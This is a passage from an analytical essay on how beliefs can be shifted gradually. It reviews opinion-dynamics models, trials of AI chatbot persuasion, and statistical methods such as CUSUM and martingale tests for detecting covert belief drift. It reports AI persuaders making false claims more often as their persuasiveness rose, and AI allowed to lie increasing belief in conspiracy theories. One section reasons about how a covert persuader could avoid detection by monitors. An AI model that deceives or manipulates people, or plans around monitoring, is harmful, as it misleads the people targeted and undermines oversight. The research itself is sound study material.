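Uncertainty therefore acts as the threshold, and *Extremism definitions in opinion dynamics models* (2020) repeats this point. In another simulation, Martins let people become more certain as they accepted each other's opinions. Their average uncertainty fell from 0.1 to about 0.00002, and by the end only opinions almost identical to their own could move them. If real people behave like this, successful persuasion makes the receiver harder to persuade, so a patient persuader has to keep shrinking the steps rather than continue at the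 same pace, as a fixed limit on the speed of change would allow.

### Ignoring distant opinions altogether

Martins points out that replacing the smooth decline in trust with a sudden drop to zero gives a bounded-confidence model. In these models, a person averages her opinion with every opinion within a fixed distance of it and ignores the rest.

In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014) ask how a persuader could exploit people's tendency to ignore opinions far from their own. Suppose a single voter holds the opinion 0.2 and listens only to opinions within 0.15 of her own. A persuader who wants her at 0.8 will have no effect by repeating 0.8. But if the persuader says 0.35, she averages the two opinions and moves to 0.275. By always stating an opinion 0.15 above her current one, the persuader moves her 0.075 each round and gets her to 0.8 in eight rounds.

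Their main example, the "campaign problem", has eleven voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, who also influence each other. The persuader states one opinion per round and wants as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625. Three start in that range, and the persuader can increase this to six after six rounds and all eleven after ten. Hegselmann and colleagues also prove that, given enough time, a persuader can bring everyone to the target if nobody starts too near the ends of the scale. In the proof, the persuader gathers the voters into a single opinion and then leads them along in small steps.

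They compare this with the DeGroot model, in which people give every opinion a fixed weight however distant it is. In that model the persuader can state the target every time, and all eleven voters in the same example can reach it after one round, so going slowly is useful only because of the confidence limit.

The best campaigns that Hegselmann and colleagues found followed no obvious pattern, and they were fragile. An early one seemed to win ten voters, but only because tiny rounding errors had put some opinions on the wrong side of a limit. When the researchers recalculated it exactly, it won only four. A real persuader would do worse, because they could only guess at people's limits.

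These limits don't depend on time. Ten rounds could take ten minutes or ten years, whereas under a speed threshold the ten-minute campaign should fail. The voters also never hold a statement against the persuader, so they ignore an absurd opinion in one round and listen to the same speaker in the next. The persuader can even profess a different opinion every round, always slightly ahead of the voters' own, without making them suspicious.

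### A model built to match social judgment theory

Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, set out to reproduce the latitudes directly. In their model the receiver first averages her belief distribution with the persuader's, then trims the result to fit what she already thought. If p is her probability for a state, q is the persuader's, and ε is the weight she puts on her own view, then

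new p is proportional to √(p × (εp + (1 − ε)q)).

Multiplying by p makes her ignore any possibility she had ruled out. If the two distributions barely overlap, the persuader has almost no effect.

For bell-shaped beliefs, Allahverdyan and Galstyan place the latitude of acceptance within two standard deviations of the receiver's favourite position and the latitude of rejection beyond three. Persuasion is most effective when the message falls between these two latitudes, in the latitude of non-commitment. The most effective report in the Bayesian example, at 2.6 standard deviations, is also in this range.

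On a yes-or-no question, however, the model predicts no such fall. A more confident persuader always moves the receiver further, because two people who disagree about the bypass still give some probability to each answer. So whether big steps fail may depend on whether the question has a range of positions or only two.

Repetition works in this model too. If a receiver gives a claim a 1% probability, a persuader keeps giving it 99%, and ε is one half, successive messages raise her probability to 9%, 26%, 43% and 58%. The third message produces the largest rise in percentage points. Allahverdyan and Galstyan similarly find that a later repetition can have the largest effect, using another measure of the distance between distributions. The apparent build-up comes from the choice of scale, because in log-odds the first message moves her most, by 2.3 nats, and each later one moves her less.

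In this model, the weight ε, which partly stands for the source's credibility, stays the same, so after a wild claim the receiver listens to the same source exactly as she did before. In the Bayesian example, a wild claim makes her discount the source's later reports as well. A report of 6 followed by a report of 1 leaves her belief at less than 0.01, although the second report alone would have moved it by 0.46.

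### A threshold that depends on what the receiver is used to

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models receivers whose tolerance depends on what they have recently heard. The simulated agents each want a reputation for honesty. They talk in pairs about how honest a member of the group is, and they sometimes lie. Each message gives a belief distribution for that member's honesty.

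A "critical" agent checks each message for surprise. She measures how much she would have to change her mind to adopt the message's belief outright, using the KL divergence between that belief and her own, and divides this by a personal scale κ to get S. She assumes that S has density e^(−S) for honest messages and (S²/2)e^(−S) for lies, so hearing the message multiplies the odds that it is a lie by S²/2. Those odds fall when S is below √2 and rise when it is above.

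If she began by giving the speaker a 50% chance of being honest, a message with S = 1 raises this to 67% and one with S = 3 lowers it to 18%. A speaker who began at 90% would still be at 67% after a message with S = 3. (The agents also use other clues, such as occasional blushing.)

The scale κ is the median of her last ten non-zero surprises divided by √π, so a message starts to look like a lie when its surprise exceeds about 0.8 times that median. Suppose the same rule applied to beliefs about the bypass, where moving from 50% to 95% has a KL divergence of 0.49 nats. A message asking for that jump would look like a lie to someone whose recent messages had a median surprise of 0.1 nats, but ordinary to someone used to surprises of 1 nat.

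Taking smaller steps does not help a persuader whose equal-sized messages are all that the receiver hears. Every message is then as surprising as the median, so S is √π and each message multiplies the odds of a lie by π/2, or about 1.57. This holds however small the messages are, because smaller steps lower her tolerance by the same proportion. To seem honest, the persuader has to be less surprising than the other people she listens to.

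Large messages can also weaken a listener's resistance. In one simulation, an agent repeatedly told three honest listeners that it was almost perfectly honest. The two who had not trusted it at the start initially became more suspicious. After five rounds, half of their last ten surprises came from this propaganda, so κ rose and they began to believe it. The most sceptical listener was affected most, because the claims had surprised it most and so raised its κ furthest. The effect faded once the claims were no longer new. With a fixed speed limit, by contrast, the sixth exaggerated claim should fail just as the first did.

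Liars in the game start from what they think the listener believes and shift it by a small amount meant to seem unsurprising. "Smart" agents defend against this by comparing a message with what the speaker probably thinks and with what the speaker seems to want them to think. If the message fits the second better, they suspect a lie. A message can therefore arouse suspicion by being too well fitted to the listener, even if accepting it would change the listener's beliefs very little.

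Listeners who distrust statements far from their own beliefs can reject honest speakers as well as liars. Across a hundred simulations with ordinary agents, the most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time, but its reputation was often only around 33%. The other agents took its frank statements for lies because they contradicted what those agents believed.

Enßlin and colleagues describe many of their rules as ad hoc and tested none of them on people. But the rule for κ is specific enough to test, for instance by giving people either ten surprising or ten unsurprising messages from other speakers before the test message.

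### Separating distance from speed

An experiment that varies only how extreme a single message is can't distinguish between these explanations, because accepting a more extreme message also requires a faster change of mind. Varying only the timing would distinguish between them. If there is a limit to how fast people can change their minds, the same messages should persuade them more when spread over ten weeks than when delivered in a day. In the models of distance and trust, the extra time makes no difference unless people hear or forget something in between.

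Changing the speaker would provide another test. Suppose one person makes a wild claim about the bypass, and then either the same person or a stranger makes a modest one. If the wild claim discredited its source, the stranger should be more persuasive. If people respond only to speed, the two should be equally persuasive.

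## The view that large, information-rich messages persuade most

Both of the previous views imply that a persuader can ask for too much, either by rushing the receiver or by advocating a position too far from her beliefs. The opposing view is that people move part of the way towards whatever a message advocates, so asking for a larger change produces a larger one. The models behind this view are decades old, but its best evidence comes from recent trials in which people changed their minds after a few minutes of dense argument from an AI chatbot.

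### Moving a fixed fraction of the way

In the proportional model, which psychologists also call the linear discrepancy model, a receiver at position x hears a message advocating position m, and

change = c × (m − x),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The DeGroot model applies the same rule to people in a group.

Suppose c is 0.2 and the receiver's support for the bypass is 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. A message advocating 10 moves her to 2, one advocating 50 moves her to 10, and one advocating 100 moves her to 20. Because c doesn't depend on distance, a message that advocates more support always moves her further, so someone who wants her at 20 should advocate 100.

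Small steps take more messages to produce the same change. Suppose a listener starts at 0. A persuader who always advocates a position 10 points above hers moves her 2 points each time and needs 25 messages to get her to 50. One who always advocates 100 moves her to 20, 36, 49 and 59, passing 50 on the fourth message. The equation doesn't include time, so the four messages could arrive in an hour or over a year.

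Cohen (1971), in *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm*, tested this model against social judgment theory and several others. Participants learned about five fictional members of a drama club, then read each member's description of the other four and gave their opinions after every message. Those opinions moved a constant fraction of the way towards each message, whatever the participant thought of the speaker. Participants' opinions of the speakers also changed, but the changes did not depend on whether they agreed with the speakers. If asking for a large change in opinion discredits a speaker, participants should have come to think less of the speakers they disagreed with.

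But few people have much at stake in a fictional drama club. Cohen accepts that social judgment theory could explain how opinions moved if participants weren't very involved, since uninvolved people reject few positions.

### Averaging and the cost of weak arguments

The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed a more general model, in which an opinion is a weighted average of everything the receiver has to go on:

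opinion = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here s₀ is her initial opinion and w₀ its weight, while each later s is the position that a piece of information supports and each w is the weight she gives it. For a single message, her opinion changes by

w₁/(w₀ + w₁) × (s₁ − s₀),

which is the proportional model with c = w₁/(w₀ + w₁). Asking for more still yields more, as long as w₁ stays the same. On the other two views, w₁ falls when a message is too distant or would change her belief too fast.

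Averaging also limits the effect of adding more arguments. Suppose the receiver starts at 50 with a weight of 2. A strong argument for the bypass, with a position of 95 and a weight of 1, moves her to 65. A second one like it moves her to 72.5. But if the second argument is weak, with a position of 60, she drops from 65 to 63.75, even though the argument favours the bypass. A persuader should therefore use many strong arguments and leave out the weak ones. If the weights are fixed, neither the order of the arguments nor the time between them matters.

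### Changing minds in a single conversation

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable return towards the old belief.

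The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about errors in the data and in how the researchers had screened participants. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief in the conspiracy theories still falls by about 20% from its initial level. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports reproducing the results in two independent experiments.

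In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people to find out which parts of the conversation matter. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, which used a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after a chat on an unrelated topic.

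Some participants in the first experiment learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, which ought to have made them suspicious. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so it might have missed a modest effect of suspicion.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that people are less defensive because a machine seems neutral.

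The conspiracy trials also allow a rough check of the proportional model. If the AI is in effect advocating a belief of zero, people who start with a stronger belief are further away and should move more under the model. Based on the second experiment's figures, the predicted difference is about 2.4 extra points of movement for each standard deviation of initial belief. The observed estimate was −0.9, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 2.0, so the model fits poorly here. Averaging can accommodate the result if people with stronger beliefs also give those beliefs more weight.

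By the same reasoning, newly formed beliefs should be easier to change. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter emerging conspiracy theories. A test of the averaging model would have to compare how much old and new beliefs change when people are given equally good counterarguments.

### Do more facts persuade more?

The largest set of trials is about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the AI's position in the average condition. Those who had initially disagreed with that position moved 15.2 points,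 as one would expect if people with further to go move further.

The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, moral appeals and the other strategies did less well. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

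This figure does not isolate the effect of adding one claim. The researchers assigned the strategies at random, but the strategies differed in more than the number of claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also uncertain, at 0.76 with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

*Just the Facts* gives a reason to doubt that the volume of information is what persuades people. When the researchers asked the AI to be brief, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, this should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the effect was an estimated 2.7 points larger, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.9. The two studies measured different kinds of belief, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits Costello and colleagues' suggestion that the right counterevidence matters more than the amount. It also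 fits the averaging model, in which cutting weak arguments does not reduce persuasion.

Information may also matter less for what people do than for what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people and found that AI could raise the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information explained the changes in attitude, but they found no evidence that it explained the changes in behaviour.

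### What happened to accuracy

In the 2025 political trials, 81% of the AI's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For instance, 62% of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective model, training and strategy would raise persuasion to 15.9 points, the number of claims per conversation from an average of 5.6 to 22.1, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to almost 30%.

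The false claims don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims may run out of true ones.

False claims seem to do the persuader little harm, though. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how often persuaders made inaccurate claims with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and found a correlation of only 0.05. This casts some doubt on the idea that receivers protect themselves by judging a source's reliability, at least when they know little about the subject.

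*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) raises the same difficulty. AI models that researchers allowed to lie could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. People who talked to the version promoting a conspiracy also trusted AI more afterwards than those who talked to the version arguing against one. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

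### How a threshold could survive these results

One reply is that someone who opens a conversation expects to learn quickly, so her threshold is higher than usual. Participants in these trials had signed up for a paid study, and many knew they were about to discuss their beliefs with an AI. They might well distrust the same arguments if they received them unasked.

The trials still show that such a threshold would have to be far higher during a conversation than in ordinary life. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from 80.5% to 65.9% in one sitting. A person whose belief changed by that much would cover a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.33, which would take more than three weeks at the limit of 0.1 per week used as an illustration earlier.

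This reply can explain almost any result unless researchers measure expectations separately. If the only evidence that people expected to learn quickly is that they accepted a fast argument, their accepting it can never be evidence against the threshold. Researchers could ask people beforehand how much they expect to learn, or lead some of them to expect a casual chat.

Splitting the argument across several messages was evidently not essential to persuasion in *Just the Facts*. In the first experiment, the AI sent three messages and belief fell by 10.9 points. A defender might call this a series of small steps, since it averages less than four points per message. But in the second experiment, some people received a single message tailored to their belief, which lowered it by 11.8 points and kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. One could treat each claim within that message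 as a separate step, but then almost any argument longer than a sentence would count as gradual.

Conversation had a clearer advantage in the 2025 political trials, where it was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 3.6 points more with another. Extra facts probably don't explain all of this, because at 0.30 points per claim, even 5.6 extra claims would add only 1.7 points. Smaller steps might account for some of the difference, but so might having one's own objections answered.

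Averages could also hide a threshold. If some people became suspicious and stopped moving while others changed their minds completely, the average could still be 14.6 points. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 23% of the people who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after the standard conversation. These people changed a great deal in a few minutes, so if they had a threshold, it didn't stop them. These results don't show whether the rest would have moved further with a slower argument.

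### The closest thing to a test of speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of pace. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. In the first two experiments, the AI moved attitudes by about 13.9 points relative to the control group, and the debaters moved them by 8.3 points.

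Rapid persuasion also led some people to switch sides. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and responded in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers added a version of the AI that wrote replies of roughly the debaters' length and waited about 92 seconds before each one. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns, so the waiting alone took nearly ten minutes. This version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the fast one, and no more persuasive than debaters who had spent about eight hours training against the AI.

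People rated the slow AI's arguments as weaker than the fast version's and said they learned less from it, by nearly 12 points on each rating. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, though they found the slow version more human. These ratings suggest that the fast AI had not been arousing suspicion, since slowing it down should then have helped.

But the slow version also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of content. Slowness may have helped a little while the loss of information did more harm. The number of claims isn't a complete explanation either, because the trained debaters matched the slow AI with only about four or five claims per conversation.

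Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that speed may help the persuader by leaving people less time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of the human persuaders, because opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade sooner. But the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

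Political opinions seem to have moved back toward where they started more than conspiracy beliefs did, though the follow-ups came at different intervals and are hard to compare. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

None of these trials varied the pace while keeping the content fixed. The brief version in *Just the Facts* cut the content without adding a delay, and the slow AI changed both content and pace. Researchers could easily use the same software to prepare long and short replies and send each kind either at once or after 92 seconds. If people distrust information that arrives too fast, the delay should make the long replies more persuasive and do little for the short ones. If only the content matters, the delay should make no difference.

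## The view that slow change leaves a trace in the record

Anyone who tries to change a person's mind secretly has to avoid detection by monitors as well as rejection by the receiver. Small steps hide a change only from a monitor who has no early answer to compare with the latest one. Slow change also gives a monitor more time to collect answers, and a very smooth rise in belief may itself look unusual.

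Most of the support for this view is mathematical. It concerns only detection and would hold whether or not receivers are suspicious of fast information.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a monitor surveys the receiver every month while her belief that the bypass will cut traffic climbs from 50% to 95% in nine steps of equal Fisher-Rao length (56%, 62%, 68% and so on). The KL divergence between each answer and the previous month's is between 0.007 and 0.008 nats. The divergence from her first answer is 0.008 nats after one month, 0.03 after two, 0.12 after four and 0.49 after nine, when it equals that of a single jump from 50% to 95%. The summed KL divergence of the small steps is low only because each step is measured from a new baseline.

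Engineers face the same choice when they watch a stream of data for "drift", a change in the distribution behind the data. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes several kinds of reference sample. A fixed window keeps the same old data until someone resets it. A sliding window moves forward with the stream, so it eventually drops the earliest data. A growing window keeps the old data and adds the new, which makes the difference between the reference sample and recent data smaller. In the bypass example, the final answer of 95% is 45 points above the first answer but only 22 points above the average of the first nine.

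Hinder and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen split can hide drift. If the receiver's belief rose to 95% and then fell back to 50% in the same way, the first and second halves of the record would have the same average. The amount of data a monitor needs to find a difference grows without limit as the difference shrinks.

A fixed baseline is useful only if it dates from before the persuasion began, and it can't distinguish manipulation from honest teaching. To make that distinction from the beliefs alone, a monitor would need to find a pattern of change that would be unlikely in someone responding properly to evidence.

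### Why a Bayesian can't expect to become more confident

One candidate is a belief that keeps moving in a predictable direction. A receiver who follows Bayes' rule can't expect this of herself, and the proof is short. Suppose she gives a claim the probability p and is about to see one of several possible signals. If P(s) is the overall probability she gives to signal s, then after seeing it

new p = p × P(s if the claim is true) / P(s).

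To find the new belief she should expect, multiply each possible new p by the probability of its signal, P(s), and add up the results. P(s) cancels, which leaves

expected new p = p × (sum over s of P(s if the claim is true)) = p,

because the probabilities of all the possible signals add up to 1. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The average uses the receiver's own view of where the evidence comes from. If a persuader secretly shows her only the favourable traffic studies, her belief can rise every month, although she never expects it to. A monitor who knew about the selection could predict the direction of her next update, even though she couldn't.

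In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) use the property to test the reasoning of AI language models. They compare the belief a model expresses at the start of its reasoning with the one it expresses at the end, then fit a line to many such pairs:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error.

For a Bayesian, β₁ should be zero. The researchers found widespread violations of this when models forecast events, considered arguments about values and judged academic papers. The models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Where the researchers could check the answers, larger violations were associated with lower accuracy.

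β₁ would miss a very simple kind of slow persuasion, though. If everyone's belief rises by five points wherever it began, the starting belief doesn't predict the change, so β₁ is zero. The drift appears in β₀ instead.

### Belief movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a test based on belief movement, the sum of squared changes in a stated probability. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals her expected reduction in uncertainty.

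They illustrate it with someone who watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and states the probability that both will be heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, her belief drops to zero and stays there, which gives a movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. If it lands heads, her belief rises to 50%, and the second coin takes it to either 0% or 100%. The movement is then 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty also falls by 3/16, from 1/4 × 3/4 to zero.

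The general proof takes one more line of algebra. For a single step from p to p′,

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1) × (p − p′).

A Bayesian's expected p′ equals p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

In the bypass, the receiver's belief rises from 50% to 95%, and her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, a drop of 0.2025. If she makes the change in a single jump, her movement (the sum of the squared changes in belief) is 0.45² = 0.2025, the same as the drop in uncertainty. If she takes nine steps of five points instead, her movement is 9 × 0.05² = 0.0225, only a ninth of what would be expected on average from someone whose uncertainty fell that much.

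Any single jump from 50% would match exactly, because 2p − 1 is zero there, so the match isn't evidence that this jump was reasonable.

Augenblick and Rabin show that a similar theorem holds for KL divergence, with Shannon entropy as the measure of uncertainty. For the single jump, the KL divergence and the fall in entropy are both 0.49 nats. For the nine weak traffic studies, entropy falls by the same amount, but the KL divergences sum to only 0.07 nats. A monitor with the whole record could therefore treat the low total as a warning sign, even though a low total is supposed to make slow persuasion inconspicuous.

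### Smooth records that aren't suspicious

That warning is weak when the monitor has only one person's record. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe makes victory slightly more likely, so an observer who follows Bayes' rule may become steadily more confident until election day.

The same could happen with the bypass. Suppose that at each step the receiver's belief will either rise by five points or fall to zero, perhaps because engineers are checking the plans for a fatal flaw. For her belief to be a martingale, the chance of getting from 50% to 95% without a fall must be 50/95, or about 53%, so more than half of rational people in her position would produce the smooth record. The theorem still holds because the other 47% have an average movement of 0.45 and an uncertainty reduction of only 0.25.

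Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single record of very small movements can never show that someone isn't a Bayesian, because a Bayesian could always have seen evidence that produced it. But a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07. So one record can reveal a non-Bayesian who keeps changing her mind, but not one who drifts smoothly.

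Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that smooth drift is also common in good forecasts. Bayes' rule requires only that the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs equal today's belief, so a forecaster can expect a small rise on most days if she also expects an occasional larger fall. Lewis imagines someone in January 2022 who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Good news for Macron might raise this to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, in which case the good news has to be twice as likely as the bad. If good news arrives, the next piece of news is slightly more likely to be good as well.

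Deadlines have a similar effect. If the question is whether a war will break out before December, each quiet week lowers the probability a little. Lewis concludes that steady movement in one direction is an unreliable sign of irrationality. A better check is calibration, or whether events that someone calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Checking calibration requires a record of someone's forecasts on many questions, and a persuader may care about only one.

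The probability of a smooth climb in belief depends on what else the receiver might have seen. Suppose the nine weak traffic studies came from an unselected literature in which results for and against the bypass were equally strong. A Bayesian starting at 50% would expect nine favourable results in a row only about once in 250 times. If the evidence were a series of safety checks, she would expect a similar climb more than half the time. A monitor who knew the traffic literature might well suspect selection, but would base that suspicion on the studies rather than on how her beliefs changed.

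### Using more people, or a known direction

A shortage of movement is easier to detect with more records. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that if 200 independent people start at 50% and eventually learn the truth, their combined movement should average 50 and fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. If each climbed to certainty in ten steps of five points, the total would be 5, well below that range. With only 20 people, though, this conservative method gives no lower limit. People who receive the same campaign about the same bypass also aren't independent, because they could all be watching the same series of safety checks succeed.

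If the monitor knows which way the persuader is pushing, a simpler test of whether the average change in belief is zero may work better. Augenblick and Rabin compared this test with the movement test on simulated people who updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 records, the simpler test rejected Bayesian updating 52% of the time, while the movement test did so 6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Augenblick and Rabin also expect the simpler test to do better against a bias towards one particular answer. But it can't distinguish persuasion from true news that happened to favour one side, especially if everyone heard the same news.

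A monitor also can't assume that ordinary people's beliefs match the theorem. Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 forecasts of world events by 3,408 people and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty would justify. Slow persuasion would cause a deviation in the opposite direction.

Random error in people's answers can hide a shortage completely. If each answer has an independent error with variance σ², every change between answers gains an average of 2σ² in movement. With a standard deviation of ten points, nine changes gain 9 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.18. Added to the 0.0225 from the smooth climb, this makes 0.2025, exactly what the theorem would lead the monitor to expect. (Errors would probably be smaller near 95%, so the real gain would be somewhat less.)

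Even if the monitor found too little movement, there would be other explanations for it. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, people show too little movement when they give new evidence too little weight, and usually also when they give too much weight to what they already believe.

### Adding up weak signs of a change

A monitor may have no stated probabilities to work from. Suppose the receiver sometimes comments on the bypass online, and the chance that a comment is favourable equals her belief. One favourable comment is weak evidence of what she believes, since half her comments would be favourable even if her belief were 50%. But a monitor can add up the evidence from many comments.

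The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. To detect a rise in the share of favourable comments from 50% to 95%, the monitor starts a running total at zero. A favourable comment adds ln(0.95/0.50), or 0.64 nats, and an unfavourable one subtracts ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.30. Whenever the total would fall below zero, the monitor sets it to zero, so that a long period without change can't cancel out later evidence. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

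Before the change, the total tends to fall, and the resets keep it near zero. Afterwards, it rises by an average of 0.49 nats per comment, the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one.

A lower threshold catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls the average run length, is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), this number grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. As a rough rule,

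average delay ≈ ln(observations between false alarms) / KL divergence per observation.

If one false alarm per 1,000 comments is acceptable, the threshold is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A change from 50% to 95% has a KL divergence of 0.49 nats, so it takes about 6.9/0.49 = 14 comments to detect. Lowering the limit to one false alarm per million comments would only double the delay. A change from 50% to 56%, the first of the nine equal steps, has a KL divergence of 0.0077 nats and takes about 900 comments to detect at the 6.9-nat threshold.

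The rule is most accurate when false alarms are very rare. For weak changes, a threshold of 6.9 keeps false alarms much further apart than the monitor required, so a lower threshold would meet the requirement and detect the change in fewer than 900 comments. Xie and colleagues show a simulated example in which the average of noisy data shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it after 60 observations. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM raises a false alarm on the same data before the shift occurs.

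By contrast, the Shewhart chart, an older tool from factory quality control, judges each observation separately. At a threshold of 6.9, it could never raise an alarm about the bypass, because even a favourable comment is worth only 0.64 nats. A monitor who keeps a running total can still detect small steps that escape one who judges each observation separately.

### Why continued drift is easier to detect

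The 900-comment figure assumes that the receiver stops at 56%. If she continues towards 95%, each later comment is stronger evidence that she has left the baseline. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) study this situation in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, with the early growth of a pandemic wave as an example. They show that the best achievable delay is roughly the time the cumulative KL divergence from the original distribution takes to reach the threshold. If the data keep drifting further from that distribution, the delay grows more slowly than the threshold.

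The same rule gives rough figures for the bypass. The table assumes that the monitor knows the path her belief would take but not when it would start, and uses a threshold of 6.9 nats.

| Comments at each of the nine steps | Comments before the alarm | Her belief at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 95% |
| 10 | 61 | 88% |
| 100 | 245 | 68% |

If she comments at a steady rate, going more slowly delays the alarm, but the alarm comes at an earlier stage of the persuasion. In the fastest case, she has reached 95% and made ten more comments there before the monitor has enough evidence. In the slowest, the monitor has enough evidence when she is only at 68%. A persuader who faces this kind of monitor should therefore move quickly, which is the opposite of what the information-rate threshold implies.

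A monitor who updates the baseline at each step loses this advantage. Suppose the receiver makes ten comments at each step, and the monitor compares them only with the receiver's belief at the previous step. The evidence then adds up to about 0.7 nats over all the steps, a tenth of what the alarm requires.

The monitor doesn't have to know the exact path. Liang and colleagues also analyse a version of CUSUM that tries a range of possible drift rates, and prove that its delay is about the same when false alarms are very rare. Detection becomes very poor if the data return to the original distribution too quickly, because evidence then builds up too slowly. In the bypass example, the persuader would escape detection in this case, but the receiver would be returning to her old opinion, so the persuasion would have failed.

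These calculations assume that the comments are independent and that the monitor knows how she used to behave. Ten comments in one heated argument provide less evidence than ten comments on separate days. She might also start commenting favourably for reasons unrelated to her beliefs, such as a new group of friends.

### How a speed limit restricts an open persuader

The martingale property also limits what persuaders can do when the receiver knows how they produce their evidence and sees all the results. If she starts at 50%, they have at most a 53% chance of getting her to 95%, however slowly they go. They can do better only if she is wrong about where the evidence comes from or doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

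In Escudé and Sinander's *Slow persuasion*, a sender who can produce information only gradually faces a Bayesian receiver who sees every result and acts on her current belief. One of the paper's examples fits the bypass well. Suppose supporting the bypass brings the council and the receiver a benefit of 3 each if it works, but costs the council 1 and the receiver 2. She supports it once her belief that it will work reaches two thirds, because her expected benefit then equals her cost of 2.

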